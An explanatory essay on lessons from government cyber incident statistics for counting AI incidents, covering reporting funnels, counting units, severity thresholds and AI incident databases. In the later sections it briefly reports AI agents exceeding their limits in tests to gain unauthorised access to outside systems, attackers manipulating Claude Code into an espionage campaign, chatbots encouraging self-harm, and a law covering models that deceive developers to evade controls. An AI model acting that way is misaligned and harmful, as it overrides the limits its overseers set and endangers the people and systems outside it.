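# What government cyber incident statistics teach about counting AI incidents

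## How an event becomes a number in an incident statistic

A cyber incident statistic is a count of harmful events affecting computer systems over a set period. These events include data thefts and attacks that shut down a network. Governments have published such counts for about two decades. In the United States, federal agencies have reported their security incidents under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) and its 2002 predecessor, and the government publishes the yearly totals. Other countries count incidents under their own rules.

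Similar totals now exist for AI incidents. An AI incident is, roughly, an event in which the use or failure of an AI system led to harm, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, a driverless car hitting a pedestrian, or a fraudster cloning someone's voice. The definition varies between counting schemes. Some accept near misses, and some also list hazards, which are events or conditions that could plausibly lead to harm but have not yet done so.

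A published number counts only the events that people noticed, traced to a cause, decided to report and fitted into a scheme's rules. Many events drop out along the way. If more drop out in one year than in the next, the total rises even if the amount of harm stays the same. Cyber statistics have had this problem long enough to give a fair idea of where AI counts are likely to mislead and where readers can rely on them.

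### From event to entry

Seven things have to happen for an event to appear in an incident statistic. The event occurs, someone notices it, someone traces it to its cause, and someone reports it. Then whoever keeps the count judges whether the event is in scope, puts it in a category and publishes a figure.

Two cases show how an event becomes a number in an incident statistic. The first is a hypothetical but ordinary ransomware attack, in which criminals encrypt an American freight company's files and demand money for the key. The second is real. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger et al., 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who poisoned himself with sodium bromide after consulting OpenAI's ChatGPT about replacing table salt.

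At the freight company, an attacker logs in with a stolen password, spends two weeks copying customer files and then encrypts the servers. Staff notice within the hour because the attacker leaves a ransom note on their screens. From the note, staff also know that the cause was a crime and not a disk failure, which is as much as a statistician needs to know about the cause. If the attacker had only copied the files, the company might never have found out.

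The poisoning was much harder to recognise. After taking sodium bromide for three months, the man went to an emergency department and told staff that his neighbour was poisoning him. He mentioned no medicines or supplements. A blood test showed too much chloride, but the reading was false because the common laboratory method measures bromide as chloride. The doctors identified the cause with help from a poison control service, and a dedicated test later showed that his bromide level was more than 200 times the top of the normal range. The diagnosis did not reveal the link to ChatGPT. The doctors learned of it when the man, by then recovering from hallucinations and paranoia, told them about his diet.

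The doctors never had the conversation log and wrote that no one will ever know exactly what ChatGPT replied. They put a similar question to an older version, ChatGPT 3.5. The answer included bromide and a remark that context matters, but no specific health warning. This makes the man's account plausible but doesn't confirm it.

Someone then has to decide whether to report the event. The freight company's managers can restore the servers from backups, tell their insurer and stop there, or they can also file a complaint with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which takes reports from the public. In the bromide case, the doctors chose to write an article for a medical journal, and news outlets reported on it. The AI Incident Database's entry for the case, *Incident 1166*, is based on the journal article and four news stories, none of which came from OpenAI.

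Whether an event is in scope depends on the scheme. The FBI centre would accept the freight company's complaint, but the FISMA figures would exclude the attack because the company is not a federal agency. The bromide case fits the AI Incident Database, whose editors accept alleged harms as well as proven ones, so the missing log did not keep it out. It would not fit California's reporting scheme for advanced AI, which covers catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control at a few large developers. Scope rules can also exclude more serious events. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the same state law did not cover a hack involving OpenAI.

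Classification determines which heading a reader will find an event under. The freight company suffered ransomware, extortion and a data breach all at once, but a table with one row per complaint can record only one of them. Software classified the bromide case under "false or misleading information" rather than human-computer interaction, both of which are among the seven broad headings in a scheme from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) explains that the tracker uses language models to classify the database's entries because the volume of reports makes human review increasingly impractical.

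The man was in hospital in 2024, but the database's editors dated the incident 5 August 2025, the day the journal article appeared, because the article did not give the exact date of admission. A yearly series based on that date counts a 2024 poisoning in 2025. Other entries use the date of the harm but are added late. The AI Incident Database (2026) has an entry on a Florida pastor who went to hospital with blood clots in his lungs in July 2025, after ChatGPT allegedly told him that his symptoms had less serious causes. He sued a year later, and the editors created the entry on 30 July 2026, which raised the 2025 total by one. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, which republishes the database's counts as a yearly series, includes a warning that figures for past years keep changing.

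*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar funnel for AI incidents, with an additional filter that requires someone to record the harm and the record to survive. The bromide case only partly passed this filter, because the hospital kept its notes but the chat log was unavailable. The paper also stresses that the biases at each stage multiply, so an incident with a moderate chance of passing each filter has a poor chance of passing them all.

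### Three kinds of source

Incident figures come from three kinds of source, and each depends on a different part of the chain.

An administrative count is a total of the reports that reach an agency in the course of its work. The FISMA figures are a cyber example, and California provides the AI example. The *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of Cal OES, the state's emergency services office, links to a portal where developers and members of the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents. An administrative count can include details that never reach the press, but an event is counted only if it passes every step, including someone's decision to report it to that agency.

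In a victim survey, researchers ask a sample of people or organisations what happened to them, whether or not they told anyone at the time. The British government asks businesses and charities such questions in its Cyber Security Breaches Survey. Because surveys can capture unreported incidents, researchers use them to estimate the dark figure, the incidents that happened but appear in no record. Surveys still miss incidents that victims never noticed, since a company that never discovered a data theft will honestly answer that it had none.

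AI has no established survey of this kind. The nearest equivalent is a commercial survey by the assessment firm SHL. According to a summary in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, SHL found that employers had later asked 19.1% of US workers replaced by AI to come back, after the systems failed to perform as expected. A survey like this can reveal failures that few employers would announce, but it covers only one type of failure and only workers who lost their jobs to AI.

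A public-source database draws on news and other published accounts. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, keeps a list of significant cyber incidents, and the AI Incident Database does the same for AI. An event can enter such a database without anyone reporting it to an agency, but a journalist, court or researcher has to make it public first. Harms that newspapers ignore will therefore be scarce in the database, however common they are.

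An event can be both a cyber incident and an AI incident. Entry 1578 in the AI Incident Database concerns a ransomware operator that reportedly used a language model to attack a company's production database. If the victim reported the attack to the police, it would appear in both cyber and AI statistics, and adding the two would count it twice.

### The AI incident databases and their sizes

For now, most published figures on AI incidents go back to two public-source databases. The older is the AI Incident Database, which McGregor founded and a non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) dates the start of the work to late 2018 and names aviation's accident archives as the model. McGregor is also a co-author of the paper by Mengesha and colleagues. Contributors send in articles, mostly from the news, and human editors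 turn them into incident records. Most submissions come from a small group of contributors. By spring 2026, 123 named people had sent in 4,932 of the 5,866 received.

The database held 1,460 incidents at that point. By late November 2026 its numbering had reached at least 1783, the highest number on the AI Incident Database's *Chatbot developers* page, although a serial number is not the same as a checked total.

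How fast such a database grows depends heavily on its staff. In the *AI Incident Roundup*, a quarterly review, Atherton (2026) listed 108 new entries for November 2025 to January 2026. The next roundup listed 109, and the one for May to July listed 148, a rise of 36% in one quarter. About 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo. Atherton, who edits the database, had seen reports of faked videos around an election there and searched the local press for earlier cases. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred in a country or period.

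The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is far larger and is automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the groups into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The OECD defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of several harms. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) quotes the list of harms, which includes injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment.

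In spring 2026 the monitor contained 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The combined figure on the OECD's site was about 17,629 in mid-September and about 18,935 in mid-November. Quoting the combined figure as a number of AI incidents includes a large share of events that harmed nobody. One hazard from November 2026 is the Norwegian government's decision to restrict new data centres because they might cause energy shortages. One incident from the same week is a fraudster's use of ChatGPT to forge documents for a fake £154 million takeover bid. The monitor counts the SHL survey, with all the workers in it, as a single incident.

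The OECD's combined total is more than ten times that of the AI Incident Database, although Mengesha and colleagues think the two probably draw on largely the same news. Hazards account for part of the gap. Since both organisations are counting events in the same world, much of the rest must come from how each collects articles and decides what counts as one incident.

Governments have barely begun to count AI incidents, and there is not yet an official total for AI incidents in general to compare with the two databases. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as states whose new AI laws deal with incident reporting, and the European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that California's law does not require public disclosure, and that no European body has a mandate to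 combine the reports or share them with the public. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a White House task force assigned one of its members to design a process for AI companies to flag incidents.

Incident reporting is further ahead for automated driving than for other uses of AI. The US road safety regulator requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, and Mengesha and colleagues put vehicle crash filings in their strongest class of evidence.

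### What a count is made of

Both databases have grown every year, but interpretations of the growth differ. Booth (2026), in TIME, presented the AI Incident Database's figures as a sign that AI's potential for harm had become clearer. Reports rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and the 2025 count had already passed the 2024 total by October. The OECD says on its monitor that incidents are getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a talk about the monitor at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, described that share as stable. Whether it is falling or stable, the share doesn't measure danger to users, because it compares incidents with the amount of AI news rather than the amount of AI use.

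Mengesha and colleagues identify the underlying problem. A raw count, they argue, mixes at least three things: how readily people observe and report incidents, how widely AI systems are in use, and how often a given amount of use leads to harm. Splitting the first of these along the steps of the chain gives an identity:

**count = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × share noticed and traced × share reported × share accepted as in scope**

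Exposure is the amount of use, or the number of systems or people, where harm could have occurred. Its unit might be a conversation with a chatbot, a mile of driving or a company connected to the internet. Multiplying the first two factors gives the number of incidents that actually happened. Each share after that applies only to the incidents left after the previous step, so "share reported" means the share of noticed and traced incidents that someone reported. Classification does not appear, because it moves incidents between categories without changing the total.

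Suppose people use an AI system 10 million times in a year, and one use in 10,000 ends in an incident. That makes 1,000 incidents. Someone notices and traces half of them, which leaves 500. People report 20% of those, or 100. The organisation that keeps the count accepts 80% of the reports, so it publishes a figure of 80.

In the second year, the number of uses doubles to 20 million. The developer has improved the system, and only one use in 20,000 now ends in an incident. The press has taken an interest, and the share of incidents reported rises to 40%.

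| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses (exposure) | 10 million | 20 million |
| Incidents per use | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Incidents that happened | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Noticed and traced (half in both years) | 500 | 500 |
| Reported (20%, then 40%) | 100 | 200 |
| Accepted as in scope (80% in both years) | 80 | 160 |

The count doubles, even though each use has become half as dangerous and the number of incidents has not changed. Multiplying the yearly changes in the five factors gives 2 × ½ × 1 × 2 × 1 = 2. A reader who has only the final 2 cannot recover the ½, because infinitely many combinations of the five factors would produce the same doubling, including one in which the system became twice as dangerous and nothing else changed.

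A steady count can be as misleading as a rising one. If the number of uses stays at 10 million but the incident rate doubles to two in 10,000 uses, incidents rise from 1,000 to 2,000. If the share reported also falls from 20% to 10%, perhaps because companies have started to fear lawsuits, the published figure is still 80.

Raw counts can still show trends. If the last three shares stay constant, their product cancels out when one year's count is divided by another's, so the count changes in proportion to the real number of incidents. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they argue that trends are more reliable than absolute numbers, as long as the method of measurement stays fixed. That condition is hard to meet. Even when it is met, the trend doesn't separate changes in exposure from changes in the rate of harm, and the two can move in opposite directions. In Mengesha and colleagues'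 case study of chatbots and self-harm, the estimated number of harmful conversations grew about 1.7-fold from 2024 to 2025 while relevant use roughly tripled, so the estimated rate of harm fell.

The shares are also averages over very different events. A fatal crash of a driverless taxi gets through almost every filter. Mengesha and colleagues contrast such a case with a credit-scoring model in a country where few people speak English. The model penalises the residents of certain postcodes until its owner replaces it, and probably no one ever reports the pattern. If dramatic incidents become a larger part of the whole, the average share noticed rises even though nobody is looking any harder. The factors are also not independent. A widely publicised death can lead people to recognise similar cases, make them more willing to report them and prompt editors to search old news, all in the same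 month.

An analyst needs information from outside the count to separate the factors, and incident reports seldom include it. Under the California statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, a report must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. That list doesn't include how many people were using the model at the time.

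## What counts as one incident

Nobody can work out those factors without first deciding what one incident is. A scheme might count each victim, each report, each criminal campaign or each faulty system as one incident. This choice can affect the total more than anything else about the count. Depending on the unit, one attack in 2023 counts as one incident, three or 2.6 million.

Whoever keeps the count has to decide which kinds of event qualify before choosing a unit. Cyber law defines qualifying events in several ways, and these definitions overlap less than the everyday word "hack" implies.

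### Incidents, breaches and crimes

The FISMA figures are based on a broad legal definition of an incident. *Fiscal Year 2025 Guidance on Federal Information Security and Privacy Management Requirements* (Young, 2025) quotes this definition. Young issued the guidance to federal agencies as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees their security reporting. The definition covers any occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority", the secrecy, accuracy or availability of data or of the systems that hold it. It also covers any "violation or imminent threat of violation" of the law or of security rules, including "acceptable use policies".

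The word "imminently" means the definition covers near misses, and the reference to acceptable use means it covers cases where staff only broke a rule about their work computers. Agencies must also report an event if they have investigated it for 72 hours without establishing its cause or whether it was malicious, and some of those events will turn out to be harmless.

A breach of personal data is a narrower category than an incident. In guidance for 2016 and 2017, OMB defined it as a loss of control, a disclosure or a similar occurrence in which an outsider gets, or may get, access to information that identifies a person. The definition also covers authorised users looking at such information for an unauthorised purpose. European data protection law also counts accidental destruction, so a hospital that accidentally wipes its only copy of some patient records may have a breach even though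 nobody read them.

A computer misuse offence depends on what a person did and knew. Section 1 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to use a computer to try to get into programs or data that the person knows they have no authority to access, even if the attempt fails. A later section covers unauthorised acts that disrupt a computer. The table applies all three definitions to the same events, and the last column assumes they happened in Britain.

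| Event | US federal incident | US federal breach of personal data | British computer misuse offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee installs a game on an agency computer, against the rules | Yes | No | Usually no |
| A thief takes an agency laptop that holds staff records | Yes | Yes | Only if someone tries to get into it |
| Attackers flood an agency's public website until it stops responding | Yes | No | Yes |
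| An agency puts tax forms with names and addresses online by mistake | Yes | Yes | No |
| A stranger guesses the password to a neighbour's home computer and logs in | No, because the system is not federal | No | Yes |

The first two rows account for 48% of the official total. OMB's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023* (2024) lists 32,211 incidents for the year to September 2023. Of these, 12,261 were "improper usage", meaning that authorised users broke their organisation's rules, and 3,135 were lost or stolen equipment. The total is a fair count of incidents as the law defines them, but it would be badly wrong to report it as 32,211 cyberattacks on the US government.

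The total also changes slightly depending on which organizations count as federal. OMB gives a second total for the same year, 32,229, in a table that includes reports from outside the executive branch.

### One attack in several units

MOVEit is a program that organisations use to send large files. In May 2023 a ransomware group exploited a zero-day, a flaw that had no fix yet, in MOVEit to steal files from organisations that used it. This was a supply-chain attack, in which criminals reach many victims through a shared supplier or product. The victims included thousands of organisations worldwide.

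OMB had no single entry for the campaign. It publishes a description of each "major incident", a category for the most serious federal cases, and there were 11 that year. One came from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency. Attackers used a zero-day vulnerability in a contractor's file transfer software to take the email addresses and survey links of about 632,000 employees of the Justice and Defense departments. FEDagent's *Over 600,000 Defense, Justice Department Employee Emails Hacked in Cyber Attack* identifies the software as MOVEit.

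Two more of the 11 almost certainly belong to the same campaign. The Department of Energy reported a zero-day in a file transfer product that affected two of its sites and about 100,000 people. The Department of Health and Human Services reported that attackers used a zero-day against two of its contractors, affecting up to 1.88 million people. OMB doesn't name the product in either entry, but FEDagent lists the health department among the agencies that disclosed harm from MOVEit.

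| Unit | Count for these three agencies |
|---|---|
| Campaign | 1 |
| Major incident on OMB's list | 3 |
| Contractor or site that the attackers reached | 5 |
| Person whose information they may have exposed | About 2.6 million |

In effect, OMB counts each agency report as one incident. More than a quarter of the year's 11 major incidents probably came from one flaw in one product, so a reader who treated all 11 as independent would misjudge how often the government suffers a serious attack.

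The same unit sometimes makes the count smaller. The Interior Department runs a personnel and payroll system for other parts of government. A developer there changed a setting and accidentally let some human resources staff see the records of employees at 36 client agencies, about 147,000 people in all. OMB counted one major incident. If each of the 36 agencies had run its own system and made the same mistake, there could have been 36 reports. Moving agencies onto shared systems can therefore lower the count without making anyone's data safer.

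A repeat of an earlier incident counts as a separate incident. In 2022 the Internal Revenue Service discovered that a coding error had published tax forms that should have stayed private. Staff fixed the error on the public server but left the data on another one, and the agency accidentally published the same forms again. OMB counted a major incident in each year.

The right unit depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how often criminals mount campaigns on this scale should count one incident. An official deciding how many investigators to send needs to count the five contractors and sites, and one estimating the cost of warning letters needs to count the 2.6 million people.

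Counting people also has problems. Adding up the agencies' figures counts anyone on two lists twice. It also gives the same weight to a work email address, which OPM considered low in sensitivity, as to a Social Security number and a medical diagnosis. A ransomware attack on a health department contractor that year affected 2.8 million people, of whom more than 1.3 million had already died.

Analysts can produce any of these totals if each row describes one breached organisation and also gives the number of people affected and the name of the campaign. OMB's entries nearly do this, but they don't name the flaw. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme already gives each publicly known flaw its own identifier, and including it in all three entries would have shown readers whether the incidents were related.

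### What qualifies as an AI incident

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) divides definitions of an AI incident into those that require actual harm and those that also include potential harm. The OECD's definition, which lists harms, is in the first group.

The OECD counts an incident as serious if it results in death or a serious form of one of the listed harms. The European Union's AI Act uses a similar list to define what companies must report.

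The AI Incident Database has a looser rule. Its editors accept "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system is implicated. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, which is Incident 8 even though no one was hurt. Under the OECD's definitions, the same event would count as a hazard rather than an incident.

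The database uses the term "issue" for harm that has not yet happened or been detected. Its editors planned to align this with the OECD's "hazard". The word "alleged" probably matters less than it seems to, because the OECD's monitor also relies on news stories and can seldom check whether an AI system caused the harm.

A third collection, the AIAAIC Repository, defines an incident as an event that "becomes public". This definition openly reflects how such collections work. It also means that a harm nobody publicises doesn't count as an incident, so leaving it out doesn't make the collection incomplete.

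California's reporting law combines harm and risk in a way that a cyber specialist might find strange. According to Sidhu and colleagues, a developer must report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, even if no one is hurt, when this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. But the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, must be reported only if it results in death or injury. Under the federal cyber definition, stealing an agency's files counts as an incident even if no further harm follows.

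### Repeated cases and grouped cases

A translation program that produces an offensive phrase will produce it for many users, and a chatbot with a small error rate can mislead thousands of people in a week. The editors of the AI Incident Database group repeated incidents under the original entry as "variants" if they have the same causes, involve the same AI system and produce similar harm.

This suits the database's purpose of helping developers avoid repeating known failures, because an engineer needs to read about a failure only once. But the number of entries is a poor measure of how often failures occur, since more victims of a known fault do not add to the total.

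In practice the grouping is uneven. Paeth and colleagues describe separate entries for crashes involving the same models of self-driving car, but also a single entry for a US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. Reports on such crashes often lack the technical details an editor would need to tell one failure from another. Disinformation entries are also uneven. A faked video of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, has its own entry, while other entries cover whole influence campaigns containing many fakes. The grouping depends largely on whether a journalist wrote about one fake or about the campaign.

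The hardest cases to count have no clear boundaries. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Some families lost their children to foster care, and the government resigned. The scandal is one entry, Incident 101, although an editor could justify counting each family separately. A yearly count has to assign it to a single year, even though no one can say exactly when the algorithm began to affect decisions and the harm to the families continued after officials stopped using it.

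The OECD's monitor tends to err the other way. It looks for related articles within a rolling four-day window, so it may treat later coverage of the same event as a new incident. A death, a lawsuit eight months later and a settlement the following year could count as three incidents. This helps explain why the monitor lists so many more incidents than the AI Incident Database.

Official registers have duplicates too. The US road safety regulator recorded 1,021 incidents involving automated driving systems in 2025, but Mengesha and colleagues note that several companies can report the same crash, and that a company may file another report about it when it learns more.

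### From 77 entries to three cases

Mengesha and colleagues tested how much these problems matter by using both databases to study chatbots and self-harm. They wanted to know in how many conversations a US user sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them, and how 2024 compared with 2025.

A language model classified each entry in the AI Incident Database as matching the question or not, and gave a low and a high estimate of the number of harmful events involved. A program then added up the estimates for the matching entries.

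It found two matches for 2024, both individual suicides. For 2025 it found 12, with a combined harm count between 10,014 and 110,025. The researchers read the 12 entries and found that only six described individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Three reported safety tests in which testers got chatbots to give harmful replies. The other three were composite narratives, which describe a general pattern. One concerned a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. Another concerned an OpenAI statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking. The last was an assessment, across several platforms, of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote self-harm and other dangers.

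Almost all of the jump comes from the OpenAI statement and the assessment of characters, and neither is a count of what the researchers were asking about. The OpenAI statement covers users who show signs of suicidal thinking, who have not necessarily had a harmful reply. The assessment covers badly designed characters rather than conversations.

The OECD's monitor doesn't allow bulk downloads, so the researchers combined several batches of up to 100 results, filtered for US cases involving chatbots or generated content and physical or psychological harm. They found eight matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025. Removing composite narratives and duplicates left one case for 2024 and three for 2025.

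| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: matching entries | 2 | 12 | 6-fold |
| AI Incident Database: entries on individual cases | 2 | 6 | 3-fold |
| AI Incident Database: assessed harm count | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | At least 5,000-fold |
| OECD monitor: matching entries | 8 | 77 | Almost 10-fold |
| OECD monitor: individual cases after cleaning | 1 | 3 | 3-fold |

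The two databases agree much better after cleaning, since individual cases tripled in both. With numbers this small, the agreement could easily be luck, but it suggests that the highest growth rates came from how the databases group news stories.

The cleaned figures are not estimates of the harm either. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that there were about 4 million harmful conversations in 2025, using company data and usage statistics and assuming that other chatbots behave much like ChatGPT. The count of three cases and the estimate of 4 million conversations can both be right, because the databases record tragedies that reached the news, while the question was about conversations, most of which only the user saw. The count of 10,014 came from asking a language model to convert recorded cases into a number of conversations.

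People also disagree about which entries match a question. Three or four people judged a sample of entries for each of two questions. Agreement between pairs of people averaged 0.68 for chatbots and 0.56 for injuries involving self-driving cars, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The language model agreed with the people at least as well as they agreed with each other, although the sample was too small to prove much.

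### A question that someone can count

The same researchers offer a template for avoiding such confusion. A countable question specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event to count, and over what period. It takes the form "Among these subjects, exposed in this way, how many of these events happened per year?" The researchers adapted the template from medicine, where doctors use a similar formula to turn a vague worry about a treatment into a question that a study can answer.

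For example, Mengesha and colleagues ask a specific question about wrongful arrests: of the people US state or local police arrested in a given calendar year on a lead from facial recognition, how many did they arrest wrongly because the software misidentified them? They ask this instead of "How many facial recognition incidents were there?", which is impossible to answer.

Each part of the question excludes something. The question leaves out a shopper whom a store guard throws out after a false match, because police made no arrest. It also leaves out an innocent person whom the software identified correctly. And it counts people rather than arrests, so a man whom police arrest twice over the same false match adds one to the count instead of two.

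The answers still depend on the source. The AI Incident Database had six matching entries for 2022 and six for 2024, but the assessed number of wrongful arrests in those entries rose from six to somewhere between 15 and 71. The American Civil Liberties Union, which compiles documented cases, had two for each year. The researchers were right not to name a trend, because asking a precise question doesn't make up for missing records, though it does help distinguish between entries, estimated arrests and documented cases.

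A question can also be too narrow. One limited to teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's help would exclude adults, and teenagers who survived. The researchers suggest watching for partial matches. If many cases fit most of the question but few fit all of it, the wording probably needs to be looser.

### Events that are both cyber and AI incidents

Some events meet both kinds of definition. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had manipulated its coding tool, Claude Code, into carrying out a large espionage campaign with little human involvement. The targets included financial institutions, technology companies and government agencies.

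An AI incident database could reasonably give the campaign a single entry. Each breached organisation could also report its own cyber incident, to a different authority and perhaps in a different country. Anyone who added the AI and cyber totals together would then count the campaign at least twice. Subtracting one wouldn't correct the total, because the AI entry covers the whole campaign while each cyber report covers one victim.

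The cases that followed in 2026 are harder to classify. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) cites incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which AI agents (systems that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision) went beyond their intended limits during tests and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The owner of an outside system would see this as an intrusion, while the developer would see it as a failure of its own product or of the test.

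The two sides would also fill in different forms. Security reporting is designed for cases with an attacker and a victim, and focuses mostly on the attacker, as Pustozerova and colleagues explain. Safety reporting is about protecting people outside the system from what it does. The owner might report an unknown intruder and the developer a test that went wrong, and a clerk with both reports might not realise that they described the same incident. The British offence requires a person who knew that the access was unauthorised. Perhaps nobody did, so a count of crimes might include neither report.

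An agent can also reach several systems in one run, or make the same mistake in many separate runs. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the field has not settled when a single AI incident begins and ends, or whether repeats and harm spread over many deployments count as one incident or many.

A shared identifier would solve the matching problem without settling that argument. If the owner's and developer's reports carried the same number, each register could keep its own entry, and an analyst could still count the event once in a combined total. CVE numbers do this for software flaws, but an agent that leaves its test environment may not have exploited any catalogued flaw. In 2024, Paeth and colleagues found no equally widespread practice for AI incidents.

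## How serious an incident must be to count

A shared identifier helps only if both reports exist, and an incident below a scheme's threshold may never be reported. The threshold is how severe an incident must be before someone has to report it or before an agency counts it. A small change in the threshold can change the count substantially, because minor incidents far outnumber serious ones and many fall just below the threshold.

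Who applies the threshold also affects whether incidents can be recounted later. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) accepts reports of all sizes and rates their severity itself. It keeps records of the cases it rated as minor, so it could count them again under a different rule. Under most compulsory schemes, the victim or developer judges the severity and files nothing if the event falls below the threshold, so the agency has no record of it to recount.

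### The British scale

The NCSC and the police rate cyberattacks in six categories.

| Category | Name | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National cyber emergency | Sustained disruption of essential services or damage to national security, with severe economic or social consequences or loss of life |
| 2 | Highly significant | Serious impact on central government, essential services, the economy or a large part of the population |
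| 3 | Significant | Serious impact on a large organisation or local government, or considerable risk to central government or essential services |
| 4 | Substantial | Serious impact on a medium-sized organisation, or considerable risk to a large one or to local government |
| 5 | Moderate | Attack on a small organisation, or considerable risk to a medium-sized one |
| 6 | Localised | Attack on an individual, or early signs of one on a small or medium-sized organisation |

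"Nationally significant" incidents are those in the top three categories. The tests contain no numbers, so someone has to judge whether an impact is "serious" or a risk "considerable". Category 3 also includes attacks that have only created a risk, so a nationally significant incident may not have disrupted anything.

The scale ranks incidents by who the victim is as well as by how much harm is done. An attack on one person belongs in Category 6 even if that person loses their life savings. This suits an agency that has to decide where to send a small team. Local police lead the response to such cases, according to Briefly's *NCSC demands action amid 50% surge in major UK cyberattacks*. A similar scale would work badly for AI incidents. When someone dies by suicide after talking to a chatbot, it would rank the death near the bottom because the direct victim is one person.

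### Three years of British figures

The NCSC's *Annual Review 2024* (2024) covers the year to August 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK: NCSC Reports 130% Spike in "Nationally Significant" Cyber Incidents* (2025) gives the figures for the following year, and Constantin's *NCSC annual review* (2026) gives those for the latest year. The NCSC's *7 things we learned* (2026) also gives the latest number of incidents handled.

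| Year to August | Reports received | Incidents handled | Nationally significant | Share of those handled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,957 | 430 | 89 | 21% |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 | 48% |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 | 24% |

From 2024 to 2025, reports fell by 12% and the number of incidents handled fell by one, but nationally significant incidents rose by 129%. A year later, nationally significant incidents fell by 61%, to below the 2024 figure.

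Of the 115 additional incidents, 109 were in Category 3, the category just above the line. In 2024 the NCSC placed 12 incidents above that category, which leaves 77 in it. In 2025 it placed 18 in Category 2 and none in Category 1, which leaves 186 in Category 3. Over the same period, the number of incidents that the NCSC handled but rated below the line fell from 341 to 225, which almost exactly offset the rise.

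Nationally significant incidents fell by 124 in 2026. If their share had stayed at 48%, there would have been about 160 among the year's 337 incidents. The smaller caseload therefore explains about 44 of the drop, and the lower share explains the other 80.

One possible explanation for this rise and fall is that serious attacks became more common and then less so. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, took the 2025 figures as a sign that the country's exposure to serious harm was growing fast, and that year's review named damaging attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer and the Co-op. The most serious cases had been increasing for longer. According to the IT company Advania (2025), highly significant incidents rose from 1 to 4, 12 and then 18 over four years.

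A few flaws in widely used products could also change the total. In 2024, six of the 89 nationally significant incidents resulted from attackers exploiting two zero-days, one in Cisco equipment and one in a Palo Alto Networks product.

The NCSC's staff may have rated borderline cases differently. If they had moved about a third of the 341 lower-rated incidents of 2024 into Category 3, that year's total would also have been 204 without any change in the attacks.

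Or the team may have chosen its cases differently. It handled 430 incidents one year and 429 the next, which may be a coincidence or may reflect how many cases the staff can manage. If their capacity is fixed and they give priority to grave cases, they will take on fewer minor ones when grave cases increase, and the share of grave cases will rise. The NCSC also finds some incidents itself. In 2024 it sent 542 individual warnings to organisations about incidents affecting them, up from 258, and a change in where it looks could change the mix of cases.

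The yearly totals fit any of these explanations, or a combination of them. One way to test the rating explanation would be to have one group of staff re-rate a mixed sample of cases from the three years, with the dates and original ratings removed. If they put similar cases from 2024 and 2025 in the same category, but the original ratings differed, the standard had changed.

The NCSC did not become more optimistic after the 2026 count fell. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported Horne's warning that incidents could soon rise sharply because AI makes it easier to find old flaws. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the use of those flaws. The count, which covers the year to August, neither contradicts nor supports the warning.

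### How severity figures get garbled

When an agency publishes a total, a serious subset and a very serious subset, reporters can easily mistake the growth of one for the growth of another. Expert Insights' *UK Sees A 50% YoY Increase In Significant Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) said nationally significant incidents rose 50%, but that was the rise in highly significant incidents, from 12 to 18. A report in Briefly gave the rise as 48%, which was actually the share of handled incidents that were nationally significant.

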